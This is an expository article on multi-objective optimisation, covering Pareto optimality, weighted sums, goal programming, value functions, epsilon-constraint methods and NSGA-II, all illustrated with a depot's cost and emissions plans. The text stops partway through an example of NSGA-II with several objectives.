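# Eliciting preferences before, during and after multi-objective optimisation

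## What is a multi-objective problem, and when can a person's preferences enter it?

Multi-objective optimisation is the part of operations research concerned with choosing a plan when several measured quantities matter and no plan is best on all of them. Such problems are common. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two from hospitals. In an outpatient clinic, shorter waits for patients mean more idle time and overtime for staff. In an emergency department, a separate pathway for minor injuries cuts waiting but requires more hours of staffing. Energy planners and managers of delivery fleets face similar conflicts between cost and emissions.

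A computer can work out which plans deserve consideration, but a person has to judge how many minutes of waiting an hour of overtime is worth. The methods in this field differ mainly in when the person supplies that judgement.

### The basic terms, on a small example

Suppose a depot has four delivery plans and wants both the cost and the emissions to be low.

| Plan | Cost (thousand euros) | Emissions (tonnes) |
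|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 14 | 16 |
| C | 20 | 6 |
| D | 16 | 18 |

An objective is a measured quantity that the optimiser has to minimise or maximise. The depot has two. A feasible plan is one that respects every constraint, such as the number of vans or the length of a driver's shift, and all four plans here are feasible. In symbols, let S be the set of feasible plans, x one plan, and f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) its values on k objectives. The problem is then:

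minimise (f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₖ(x)) subject to x ∈ S

For the depot, k = 2, S = {A, B, C, D} and f(A) = (10, 20). Maximising a quantity such as punctuality is equivalent to minimising its negative.

Most real problems are harder than choosing from a table of four rows. *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) separates problems with a short, known list of alternatives from problems in which the alternatives, perhaps infinitely many, are described only by constraints. In the second kind, the computer has to generate plans before anyone can judge them. The depot problem is of the first kind, but its definitions apply unchanged to the second.

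One plan dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

x dominates y if fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i, and fⱼ(x) < fⱼ(y) for at least one j

Plan B dominates plan D because it costs two thousand euros less and emits two tonnes less. Neither A nor C dominates D, because A emits more than D and C costs more. Only B rules D out, so if the vans that B requires broke down, D would be worth considering again.

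A plan is Pareto-optimal if no feasible plan dominates it. A qualifies because no plan is cheaper, and C because no plan is cleaner. B qualifies because A is dirtier, C is more expensive and D is worse on both counts. The Pareto set is therefore the set of plans {A, B, C}, and the Pareto front is the set of their objective values, {(10, 20), (14, 16), (20, 6)}. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who developed the idea in 1896, although Miettinen notes that Francis Edgeworth had stated it in 1881. Many authors call Pareto-optimal plans "efficient", "noninferior" or "nondominated".

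Two further points mark out the range of what is on offer. Write P for the Pareto set. The ideal point z\* collects the best value of each objective among the Pareto-optimal plans, and the nadir point zⁿᵃᵈ collects the worst:

zᵢ\* = min fᵢ(x) over x ∈ P, and zᵢⁿᵃᵈ = max fᵢ(x) over x ∈ P

For the depot, the ideal point is (10, 6), which combines the cost of A with the emissions of C. No plan achieves it. If one did, the objectives would not conflict and there would be nothing to decide. The nadir point is (20, 20), which combines the cost of C with the emissions of A.

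The ideal point is fairly easy to compute, because it takes one ordinary optimisation per objective. The nadir point is harder to find. The usual shortcut is a payoff table, which takes the plan that minimises each objective and lists its scores on all the objectives. The worst entry in each column is then used as the nadir value. Here the rows are A (10, 20) and C (20, 6), and the columns give 20 and 20, which is correct. With two objectives this works as long as the plans in the table are Pareto-optimal, because the cleanest plan on the front is also the most expensive. With three or more objectives, the worst value of some objective may belong to a compromise plan that isn't in the table. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, say that no constructive method exists for finding the nadir point of a nonlinear problem. The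 "worst case" that planning software displays is therefore often an estimate.

### Why calculation cannot rank A, B and C

Going from A to B costs 4,000 euros and saves 4 tonnes, or 1,000 euros a tonne. Going from B to C costs 6,000 euros and saves 10 tonnes, or 600 euros a tonne. These ratios are trade-offs determined by the plans, but whether a tonne is worth 600 euros, or 1,000, depends on the person choosing. The amount of one objective a person would give up for a unit of another and feel no worse off is called the marginal rate of substitution.

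Dominance orders only some pairs of plans, so it cannot settle the choice. Miettinen notes that (1, 1) is less than (3, 3), but that (1, 3) and (3, 1) cannot be ordered this way. Mathematically, all Pareto-optimal plans are equally good solutions. Choosing one requires information that the objectives do not contain, so the theory adds a decision maker, the person or group whose preferences determine the choice. The decision maker is usually also responsible for the result. Miettinen distinguishes the decision maker from the analyst, a human or a program that handles the mathematical side.

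A value function U represents such preferences formally. It gives each combination of objective values a score, which is higher for combinations the decision maker likes better. Managers can have different value functions without any of them being mistaken. One who is short of cash might score A highest, one whose city is about to tax emissions heavily might prefer C, and one who wants some improvement but cannot spend more than 15,000 euros will choose B. If anyone could write down U exactly, the problem would reduce to maximising a single number, but Miettinen thinks it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, for people to specify their own value function.

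If the decision maker always prefers less cost and less emission, other things equal, then the best plan under U must be Pareto-optimal, because any dominated plan would score below the plan that dominates it. We can therefore safely discard D before asking anyone about their preferences, even if we know little else about U.

In *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, Özer and Wolfert (2026) dispute the assumption that each objective should be either minimised or maximised. For staffing levels, noise, operating temperature or a completion date, people may want a target value, with both more and less being worse. Özer and Wolfert constructed six small problems with two objectives each and tried all four combinations of minimising and maximising. In some of the problems, the most preferred alternative was on none of the four fronts, so a person choosing from the fronts could never have picked it. For example,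 if any value of one objective can go with any value of the other, the feasible values form a rectangle and each front is a single corner, so a favourite in the middle is on none of them.

The paper's logic is sound, but the practical threat looks smaller than its tone suggests. The paper advocates a rival method, which maximises the combined preference over all feasible plans and so is guaranteed to find the favourite. It also says that the six problems are not meant to show how often the failure occurs. An ordinary repair is to make the distance from the target the objective to be minimised, though this requires somebody to have noticed that a target exists.

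The table may also leave out an objective that matters. Miettinen's lecture slides, *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization*, warn that ignoring everything outside the Pareto set is acceptable only if no objective is unexpressed or merely approximated. D is worse than B on both cost and emissions, but it might belong in the Pareto set if a third objective also mattered to the depot.

### Four answers to the question of timing

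The standard classification comes from Hwang and Masud's (1979) survey, *Multiple Objective Decision Making*. It sorts methods by when the decision maker expresses preferences: never, beforehand (a priori), progressively (interactive) or afterwards (a posteriori). Cohon and Marks (1975), in *A review and evaluation of multiobjective programing techniques*, had already sorted methods for water resource planning in a similar way, into those that generate alternatives, those that rely on prior preferences and those that help people define preferences iteratively. Hwang and Masud's scheme also has a class for methods that use no preferences.

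A no-preference method needs no input from the person and little computation. The best-known example, the method of the global criterion, picks the feasible plan closest to the ideal point. Which plan is closest depends on how distance is measured, as the depot example shows. On the raw numbers, the straight-line distances from the ideal point (10, 6) are 14 for A, about 10.8 for B and 10 for C, so C wins. If each objective is first divided by its range from ideal to nadir, 10 for cost and 14 for emissions, so that euros and tonnes are on a comparable scale, the distances become 1 for A, about 0.82 for B and 1 for C, and B wins. If the two rescaled shortfalls are added instead, A and C tie for first place at 1 and B comes last at about 1.11. Each version therefore involves a preference chosen by an analyst, perhaps without recognising it as one. No-preference methods make sense when no decision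 maker is available, or as a way to find a starting plan for another method.

With an a priori method, the person states weights, goals or an order of importance before seeing any plans. The computer then often has only one optimisation to run, but the person has to judge trade-offs they have not seen. A depot manager may ask for at most 12,000 euros and at most 10 tonnes when no plan meets both limits, or ask for 18 tonnes and never learn that 6 was possible. The source of the weights can also be a problem. Boresta and colleagues observe that analysts in healthcare and other scheduling work often choose weights informally and then treat them as fixed, though the weights may differ between stakeholders and change with operating conditions. Asking patients, providers and managers properly is slow and difficult to repeat.

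In a posteriori methods, the computer first produces the Pareto set, or a representative part of it, and the person then chooses from it. The person can see what is available and doesn't have to express preferences in the abstract. But the computer may have to solve a great many problems, most of whose answers nobody will want. The results are also harder to display with five objectives than with two, which can be plotted as a curve. Choosing might become a burden too if there are several hundred depot plans to compare instead of three. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) follows a newer classification that lists "pruning", the reduction of a large Pareto set to a small representative subset, as a separate class beside the a priori, interactive and a posteriori approaches.

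In an interactive method, the person sees one or a few plans, says what should change, sees new plans, and continues until satisfied. Each answer can be small, and the person can take it back. The computer calculates only plans suggested by the answers, but it has to do so while the person waits. The method also requires the decision maker's time, which a hospital director may not have. Miettinen and colleagues argue that interactive methods save computation, keep the number of comparisons low, and let people learn both what is attainable and what they want. People who design interactive methods, including Miettinen, make this argument. Experiments are needed to determine whether users learn more or choose better.

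A method can belong to more than one class, depending on how it is used. The weighted sum, for example, multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. It is a posteriori if the analyst runs it with many weights and shows the decision maker all the plans, a priori if the decision maker chooses the weights at the outset, and interactive if she revises them after each result. Miettinen describes all three uses, and cites a 1983 review which concluded that every classification it considered produced exceptions in more than half of the cases.

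Working systems deliberately mix the classes. Allmendinger, Ehrgott and colleagues (2015), in *Navigation in Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, review tools with which a person moves through a set of plans and watches the objective values change. They label four of the six tools they tabulate a posteriori, because the computer prepares the set of plans, or an approximation of it, in advance. Yet the person using one steers step by step, as in an interactive method. It is therefore more useful to ask which preferences a real system collects, and when, than which of the four classes it is assigned to.

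### What a good method should achieve

Miettinen remarks that selecting a method is itself a multi-objective problem, and the criteria do conflict. Cohon and Marks used three: computational efficiency, how explicit the trade-offs are, and how much information the method generates for the decision. In the slides, Miettinen gives more weight to the person, who should get an overall view of the Pareto set, not have to spend too much time, and be convinced at the end that the final plan is the most preferred one or close to it. Five tests cover most of these criteria.

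The quality of the final choice is the most important test of a method and the hardest to apply. An experimenter can check whether the chosen plan is Pareto-optimal, so a method that leads the depot to D has failed. But a choice among A, B and C can only be judged by the decision maker's own preference, which nobody can observe directly. An experimenter can assign people a value function and measure how close they get to its optimum, or ask them how satisfied they are. The two measures may disagree, since a person can be content with B without having looked at C.

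Effort means the time taken, the number of questions and the difficulty of each question. Ten easy comparisons may tire a person less than one demand for exact weights. Learning about trade-offs means the person finds out, for example, that the step from B to C cuts emissions more cheaply than the step from A to B. Computing time matters in two ways, as the total time before a set of plans is ready and as the wait between one answer and the next. A night of computation is acceptable for a plan that will stand for twenty years but too slow for a van that leaves in ten minutes.

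The remaining test is accountability, meaning whether the decision maker can explain the choice to those who have to live with it. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a complaint that most current interactive methods are effectively black boxes, in which people state preferences and receive a plan without knowing how their preferences led to it. A manager who chooses C over A spends an extra 10,000 euros to avoid 14 tonnes, and the owner of the depot is entitled to hear why. Even if C was the right plan, it is a poor explanation to say only that the manager answered the questions and the program stopped there.

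## What happens when the trade-offs are fixed before optimising?

In an a priori method, the depot manager can fix her preferences as weights, an order of priority, targets, or a value function that an analyst builds from her answers to questions. The choice matters because each of the depot's four plans can win under at least one method, including D, which B dominates.

### The weighted sum

A weighted sum is the simplest scalarisation, meaning a formula that turns several objectives into one number so that an ordinary solver can optimise it:

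minimise w₁f₁(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x) subject to x ∈ S, where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights add up to 1

For the depot, put a weight w on cost in thousands of euros and 1 − w on emissions in tonnes. The scores, of which the lowest wins, are:

- A: 10w + 20(1 − w) = 20 − 10w
- B: 14w + 16(1 − w) = 16 − 2w
- C: 20w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 14w

D always scores two points worse than B. B scores better than A only when w is below 0.5, and better than C only when w is above 0.625. No weight meets both conditions, so B never has the best score, even though it is Pareto-optimal. B comes closest to the best score at w = 7/12, where A and C tie at about 14.17 and B scores 14.83. C has the best score below that weight, and A has the best score above it.

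A graph with cost on one axis and emissions on the other shows why. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and minimising the score means sliding that line towards the origin until it touches the last feasible plan. At B's cost of 14,000 euros, the line from A to C passes through 14.4 tonnes, but B emits 16. B is therefore farther from the origin than the line from A to C, so the sliding line always reaches A or C last. If B had emitted 14 tonnes, it would have had the lowest score for weights between about 0.57 and 0.6.

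A Pareto-optimal plan that is best under some set of weights is a supported solution, and one like B that is best under none is unsupported. Unsupported solutions arise when decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to buy a van or open a ward, and in nonlinear problems with a non-convex front. They do not arise in linear problems where plans can be mixed freely. If the depot could run A on 60 per cent of days and C on the other 40, it would average 14,000 euros and 14.4 tonnes, which would dominate B.

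Das and Dennis (1997) explain this failure geometrically in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. They also examine why evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced plans, even on a well-behaved front. At the depot, eleven runs with w rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 give C six times and A five times. A manager who picks a moderate weight to get a moderate plan will get an extreme one, and won't learn from the runs that B exists.

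If a tonne is worth the same to her at every level of cost and emissions, B isn't her best plan and she has lost nothing by using the weighted sum. The method harms people for whom that value changes, such as a manager who will readily pay for the first few tonnes but cannot spend more than 15,000 euros.

### Priorities and targets

Lexicographic ordering replaces weights with a ranking of the objectives. The solver first finds the lowest possible value of the most important one, then minimises the second among the plans that achieve it, and so on:

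f₁\* = min f₁(x) over x ∈ S, then f₂\* = min f₂(x) over those x ∈ S with f₁(x) = f₁\*, and so on

The depot gets A if cost is ranked first and C if emissions are. In both cases the second objective has no effect, because it is only used to break ties and there are none. A manager who ranked cost strictly first would refuse to spend one extra euro to eliminate all the depot's emissions, which few managers can mean.

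The usual repair is to set a tolerance, δ, and minimise emissions among the plans that cost at most δ more than the cheapest. A tolerance of 3,000 euros leaves A as the answer, 4,000 gives B and 10,000 gives C. The manager wanted a ranking to avoid naming a trade-off, but she names one when she sets δ. Strict ranking fits better where one objective really comes first, as in some radiotherapy planning.

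Goal programming starts from targets. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson first used it in 1955, to estimate executive pay. The person gives a goal gᵢ for each objective, and the solver minimises the unwanted deviations from the goals:

minimise w₁d₁⁺ + … + wₖdₖ⁺ subject to fᵢ(x) − dᵢ⁺ + dᵢ⁻ = gᵢ for every i, x ∈ S, and all dᵢ⁺, dᵢ⁻ ≥ 0

Here dᵢ⁺ is the overrun on objective i and dᵢ⁻ the amount by which the plan comes in under the goal, which carries no reward. Since euros and tonnes cannot sensibly be added, analysts first divide each overrun by something, usually the goal itself or the range of the objective. Another version, Chebyshev goal programming, minimises the largest overrun instead of the sum. Suppose the manager asks for 12,000 euros and 10 tonnes, with equal weights:

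| Plan | Overruns (thousand euros, tonnes) | Sum, as shares of the goals | Sum, as shares of the ranges | Largest overrun, as a share of its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| B | 2, 6 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| C | 8, 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| D | 4, 8 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The first version selects plan C, and the other two select plan B. Goal programming can therefore find the plan that no weighted sum finds, but the result depends on a divisor the manager may never have heard of.

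Modest goals cause a different problem. If she asks for 18,000 euros and 19 tonnes, B and D both meet the goals with no overrun, so the solver may return D even though B dominates it. A person who is knowingly "satisficing", Herbert Simon's word for accepting whatever is good enough, may be content with D. But nobody would knowingly pick D over B, so careful implementations add a second run that improves the plan until nothing dominates it. Interactive methods also use targets, as reference points that the person revises after each result.

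### A value function built from questions

The most thorough a priori method comes from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. An analyst questions the decision maker and builds an explicit value function from the answers, most often an additive one:

v(x) = k₁v₁(x) + … + kₖvₖ(x), where the weights k₁, …, kₖ add up to 1

Each vᵢ converts one objective into a score from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best, and the solver maximises the total. Adding the scores makes sense only if the rate at which the person would trade one objective for another does not depend on the levels of the rest. If a hospital director cares about overtime only when wards are full, a sum of separate scores cannot represent her preferences.

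To find the weights, the analyst can ask about swings, which are moves from an objective's worst value to its best. The manager imagines a plan with the worst value on both objectives, 20,000 euros and 20 tonnes, and says which objective she would move to its best value first. If she chooses to cut emissions from 20 tonnes to 6, that swing gets 100 points. She then scores the other swing, from 20,000 euros to 10,000, relative to the first. If she gives it 80 points, the weights are 100/180 ≈ 0.56 for emissions and 80/180 ≈ 0.44 for cost.

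In Keeney and Raiffa's trade-off procedure, the analyst instead asks the manager for a point of indifference, such as the cost at which a plan emitting 6 tonnes would be exactly as good as plan A. If she answers 22,500 euros, she is willing to pay 12,500 euros more to emit 14 tonnes less. That is about 893 euros per tonne, the same rate her swing weights imply.

With straight-line scores, this is a weighted sum again, and C wins. But scores can also be curved. Suppose cutting emissions from 20 tonnes to 16 takes the depot below a local limit, and the manager says this step alone is worth 60 per cent of the whole improvement from 20 to 6. With cost still scored on a straight line, the totals become 0.44 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.56 for C. B is now the best plan because of the curved emissions score, and the reason for choosing it is on record.

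### Why a weight is an exchange rate

A weight of 0.5 on each objective sets an exchange rate between their units, though people often read it as saying that the two are equally important. With cost in thousands of euros and emissions in tonnes, a weighted sum with w = 0.5 values a tonne at 1,000 euros, and C scores best. If someone enters the costs in single euros and keeps the weights, a tonne is valued at one euro and A scores best, even though nobody's opinion about the climate has changed.

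Dividing each objective by its range removes the units, but the price of a tonne then depends on the ranges. The depot's ranges are 10,000 euros and 14 tonnes, so equal weights price a tonne at about 714 euros, and A and C tie. Suppose there is a fifth plan, E, which costs 30,000 euros and emits 5 tonnes. Hardly anyone would choose it, since it costs 10,000 euros more than C and saves only one more tonne. But including E widens the ranges to 20,000 euros and 15 tonnes, which raises the price of a tonne to about 1,333 euros, and C then clearly beats A.

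Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the rule for correcting this. If the range of objective 1 changes while the others stay as they were, its weight should become

w₁′ = Tw₁ / (Tw₁ + 1 − w₁)

where, for straight-line scores, T is the new range divided by the old. A wider range calls for a larger weight. At the depot both ranges grow, cost by a factor of 2 and emissions by 15/14, and applying the same reasoning to both raises the weight on cost from 0.5 to about 0.65. A and C then tie again, as they should.

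### Do people adjust their weights to the ranges?

When the range of an attribute changes, people mostly do not adjust their weights, or do not adjust them enough. In their first experiment, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt taught 24 psychology students the simple multi-attribute rating technique, a direct method in which the least important attribute gets 10 points and the others get multiples of that. The students weighted six attributes for each of two choices, one among five apartments and one among five sites for a liquefied natural gas plant. They then repeated both tasks with one range changed, such as a maximum of 15 break-ins a year in the neighbourhood instead of 20. They had explicit instructions to take ranges into account.

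Four students could not follow the procedure. The other 20 made 40 revisions. Nineteen of these went in the right direction, about as many as expected by chance, and one was correct. However, the required changes were small, typically under 20 per cent, so ordinary noise in the answers could have hidden some sensitivity.

In the second experiment, which removed that excuse, another 69 students saw three cars described only by petrol mileage and weight, and learned that the experimenter considered mileage twice as important. The experimenters then doubled every mileage figure, so the ratio of the importance weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1. They asked 34 of the students whether the importance weights should change; 24 said no and five gave the exact answer. They explained to the other students that the importance weights had to change, which seems to have confused them. Many could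 not produce weights that added up to one, and about two-thirds of the usable answers changed the weights in the wrong direction.

Later work found some adjustment. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and obtained weights in two ways, by direct ratio judgements and by regression. People adjusted less than the theory requires with both methods, but the shortfall was smaller with regression. The study's index of range sensitivity divides the actual change in the odds, w/(1 − w), by the required change, so it is 0 for someone who ignores the range and 1 for someone who adjusts fully. A student who moved from 2:1 to 3:1 in the car problem would have scored 0.5. The study's subjects averaged 0.34, according to a table of past results in Monat (2009), *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria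 decision analysis*.

The wording of the question also affects the weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested three methods in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the attribute's range, while swing and trade-off judgements did, but not enough. Monat, reviewing the literature, puts the index of range sensitivity in these experiments at 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swings and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. This is good evidence for asking about swings or trade-offs rather than how important something is.

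Trade-off questions can also bias the weights they elicit. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people choose among apartments with three attributes. They found that the resulting weights depended on which attribute the analyst used as the reference in every comparison. Using both the most and the least important attribute as references reduced the bias.

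How much these errors matter depends on the plans. In the first experiment with students, the wrong weights changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases. Monat constructs an example where the errors do matter. Three cars cost between 15,900 and 16,100 dollars, and the buyer gives price a weight of 0.7. If price scores run from 0 to 10 across that 200-dollar difference, the cheapest car wins, even though it is no better than the others on anything else. It still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer adjusts her weights about as well as Fischer's subjects did with swings.

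Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale from the person's experience, by asking what price would be excellent and what price terrible, and then to leave the importance weights alone. He tried this with 42 students and staff at his university. Swing weights scored the cheapest car above a slightly better one costing 100 dollars more for 14 per cent of them, while the fixed scales did so for nobody. This result is weaker than it looks, because preferring to keep 100 dollars over gaining one mile per gallon and one point of style is not a mistake. Monat also chose examples in which stretched scales were likely to do badly, and von Nitzsch and Weber found no advantage in weights based on an "intuitive range". Monat replies that they did not ask people for the ends of their own scales.

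Fixed scales have a practical attraction for optimisation. Nobody knows the objectives' true ranges before the solver has run, so a swing question asked then has to use guesses. An analyst can first compute the ideal point and estimate the nadir point, but that means doing some optimisation before the person states any preference.

### When it makes sense to decide first

All this supports the main objection to a priori methods, that people cannot state rates for trade-offs they have not seen. Allmendinger and colleagues say the decision maker must already have some understanding of the feasible ranges, how the objectives depend on each other, and her own preferences. If preferences also evolve during the search, as Miettinen and colleagues hold, the rate the manager gives before seeing the plans is provisional.

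A rough estimate of the trade-off is sometimes enough. With a weighted sum, the depot manager does not need to know whether a tonne is worth 893 euros or 950, only whether it is worth more than 714. But that threshold comes from the plans, so she cannot know before optimising how precise her estimate must be.

Speed is the most obvious reason to fix preferences first. The weighted sum takes one optimisation and lexicographic ordering at most one per objective, and no one has to be present when the computer finishes. For a van that leaves in ten minutes, there may be no alternative. But careful swing questions also take time, and a manager who dislikes the result will change the weights and run the program again. She is then using an interactive method without its conveniences. Fixing preferences first saves time when one round of questions serves hundreds of runs, but it may not for a single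 large decision.

Consistency matters when many similar cases come up. If one depot pays 1,000 euros to avoid a tonne of emissions while another declines to avoid a tonne for 600, the company could move money from the first to the second and emit less for the same total cost. A common rate prevents this waste, but a common set of weights may not, because software that rescales the objectives to each day's range will apply a different price each day, as plan E showed. The company should therefore fix either the rate in euros per tonne or the ends of the scales. Because a wrong rate would affect every depot every day, it is sensible to show the manager the plans it produces for a sample of past days before it becomes policy.

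Deciding first also lets decision-makers justify the trade-offs publicly before anyone knows who will gain. Citizens can debate whether 800 euros is a reasonable price for a tonne of emissions without knowing which depot will have to pay it. If the city instead announced that emissions count for 40 per cent, it would be much less clear what citizens were approving. Swing weights can even mislead. In Monat's example, all the bridge designs far exceed the safety standard, so small differences in safety deserve little weight, but an authority that published a tiny weight for safety would appear not to care about it.

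This can work even if the public does not know the final alternatives. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe a 1977 evaluation of nuclear waste disposal in which experts had given weights for ranges often much wider than those of the actual sites. The analysts, Harry Otway and Ward Edwards, recalculated the weights by formula instead of asking the experts to revise them. That was probably better, given how badly the students revised theirs. Recalculating does, however, assume that the experts had the original ranges in mind when they answered.

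The last reason for fixing the rule beforehand is that it stops people from choosing one to suit a result they favour. The objection weakens this reason least. At the depot, someone who wants C can propose equal weights on thousands of euros and tonnes, someone who prefers A can propose 0.6 and 0.4, and a supporter of B can argue for keeping the largest overrun small. Each proposal sounds reasonable. Fixing the rule beforehand prevents this even if the rate is poor, because the protection comes from choosing the rule before seeing the results.

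Fixing the trade-offs beforehand gives incomplete protection if the person proposing the rule can already guess the plans, or can later add one like E that changes the ranking through rescaling. It also binds an honest manager who sees the results and realises that she had the rate wrong. An organisation can let her change it, provided she records the old rate, the new one and her reason, and applies the new rate to the other depots.

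## How is a Pareto set computed and shown to the person who must choose?

If the depot manager cannot say in advance what a tonne of emissions is worth to her, the computer can work out the plans first and let her choose among them. Mavrotas and Florios (2013) argue for this a posteriori approach in *An improved version of the augmented epsilon-constraint method (AUGMECON2)*. The decision maker isn't needed until the computing is finished, which helps if she is hard to reach, and she can trust her choice more if the search has missed no good plans. How many good plans the search misses depends on the algorithm.

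### The epsilon-constraint method

The epsilon-constraint method minimises one objective and turns all the others into limits:

minimise f₁(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ εᵢ for i = 2, …, k, and x ∈ S

For the depot, the method finds the cheapest plan that emits at most ε tonnes. A limit of 20 gives A, any limit from 16 up to just under 20 gives B, and any limit from 6 up to just under 16 gives C. The method therefore finds B, which no weighted sum can. It can find every Pareto-optimal plan, because each one is the answer when the limits equal its own objective values.

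An analyst who doesn't know those values can try a grid of limits running from the ideal value to the nadir value. Ten evenly spaced limits between 6 and 20 tonnes are about 1.56 tonnes apart. The seven tightest all give C, the next two give B and the loosest gives A, so seven of the ten runs only repeat a plan that another run finds. The solver can also return a dominated plan when two plans tie on cost. If another plan cost 10,000 euros but emitted 19 tonnes, it would dominate A, yet a solver told only to minimise cost under a limit of 20 tonnes might still return A.

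The augmented version, AUGMECON, which George Mavrotas introduced in 2009, deals with ties by giving a tiny reward for any part of a limit that a plan leaves unused. Rewritten for minimisation, the formula in AUGMECON2 is:

minimise f₁(x) − η(s₂/r₂ + s₃/(10r₃) + … + sₖ/(10ᵏ⁻²rₖ)) subject to fᵢ(x) + sᵢ = εᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 2, …, k, and x ∈ S

Here sᵢ is the unused part of limit i, rᵢ is the range of that objective, and η is a number between 0.000001 and 0.001. The reward is too small to noticeably affect the main objective, but it guarantees that no other solution dominates the answer. The powers of ten make the solver break ties on the second objective first, then on the third, and so on.

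AUGMECON2 also skips runs based on how much of the limit is unused. At the depot, it would start with the loosest limit, 20 tonnes, and get A, which leaves nothing unused. The next limit, 18.44 tonnes, gives B, which emits 16 tonnes and leaves 2.44 unused. That is more than one step of the grid, so the next limit would give B again and the program skips it. The limit of 15.33 tonnes gives C and leaves 9.33 unused, which is exactly six steps, so the program skips the six remaining limits, having found all three plans in three runs.

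Mavrotas and Florios show that the method finds the whole Pareto set if the objectives take only whole-number values and the grid has steps of one unit and extends as far as the nadir point. With three or more objectives, a payoff table may give the wrong nadir point, so they advise calculating it by a separate method or using a bound pessimistic enough to be safe, which requires some extra runs.

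A coarser grid gives a weaker but still useful guarantee. Any Pareto-optimal plan missing from the results meets the first limit at or above its emissions, so the plan the solver returned for that limit costs no more (apart from the effect of η) and emits less than one step more. With ten limits, the depot manager therefore misses out on an emissions reduction of less than 1.56 tonnes, which is worth less than 1,400 euros to her if she values a tonne at 893 euros. The argument works for any number of limited objectives, as long as the solver completes each run. On hard problems analysts often stop it early, and a plan it returns may then be slightly dominated.

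The guarantee requires many more runs as objectives are added, because every combination of limits needs its own run. GAMS's *epscm.gms*, an example model for planning electricity generation, has three objectives: cost, carbon dioxide and dependence on imported oil and gas. Trying ten limits on each of two objectives while optimising the third takes 100 runs. With five objectives, it would take 10,000 runs, or about a week at one minute per run.

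Skipping helps, but not enough to change this pattern. Mavrotas and Florios tested AUGMECON2 on knapsack problems, which involve selecting items without exceeding capacity limits. With 100 items and two objectives, it found all 121 points of the front in 144 runs and 40 seconds. With 100 items, three objectives and one more capacity limit, the front had 6,500 points, and finding them took 103,049 runs and 33 hours. The full grid would have had about 1.5 million combinations, and the older version of the method had not finished after 48 hours.

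### An evolutionary algorithm

Computing the whole front is infeasible for many combinatorial problems, as *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) points out, so the aim is to approximate it with plans that lie close to the front and are well spread along it. In other problems, the objective values come from a simulation, such as a model of patients moving through an emergency department, and there is no formula to give to a solver.

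Planners then often use evolutionary algorithms, which improve a whole population of plans at once. The best known is the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II), which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, designed to produce many different trade-offs in a single run. It starts with N random plans and repeats three steps:

1. Breed N new plans. To choose each parent, the algorithm draws two plans at random and takes the better one. It then combines parts of two parents and makes small random changes.
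2. Put the old and new plans together and sort all 2N into layers. The first layer contains every plan that no other plan in the pool dominates. The second contains those that no other plan dominates once the first layer is gone, and so on. At the depot, A, B and C form the first layer and D the second.
3. Fill the next population with whole layers, starting from the first. When a layer is too big for the places left, keep the plans in it that have the largest crowding distance.

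Crowding distance measures how much room a plan has around it. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the layer by that objective and divides the gap between the plan's two neighbours by the objective's range in that layer. The crowding distance is the sum of these shares. The plans at either end get an infinite distance, so the algorithm tends to keep them. Suppose the depot also has a plan F, which costs 13,000 euros and emits 17 tonnes. Its neighbours are A and B, so its crowding distance is 4/10 + 4/14 ≈ 0.69. B's neighbours are F and C, so its crowding distance is 7/10 + 11/14 ≈ 1.49. If there is room for only three plans, the algorithm drops F, which is sensible because F is almost the same as B.

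In general, NSGA-II guarantees only that the plans in its final first layer do not dominate one another. The algorithm may have missed a plan that dominates several of them, and the output would not show this.

Theorists have proved more precise results about artificial problems, especially OneMinMax, in which a "plan" is a string of n zeros and ones and the two objectives are to maximise the number of zeros and the number of ones. Every string is Pareto-optimal and the front has n + 1 points, so the algorithm only has to spread its population out. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, report that NSGA-II finds the whole front efficiently if its population is at least four times the size of the front. If the two sizes are equal, it misses a constant fraction of the front for an exponentially long time. Users seldom know how big the front is, as *Approximation Guarantees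 for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) observes, so they cannot be sure that their population is large enough.

With three or more objectives, a larger population does not solve the problem. Zheng and Doerr prove that NSGA-II then misses a constant fraction of the front for an exponentially long time, even if the population is many times the size of the front. They attribute this to the crowding distance, which treats each objective separately. One of their examples has five plans scored on four objectives, all to be maximised:

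| Objective | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Balanced plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 101 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second | 101 | 99 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 99 | 101 | 100 |
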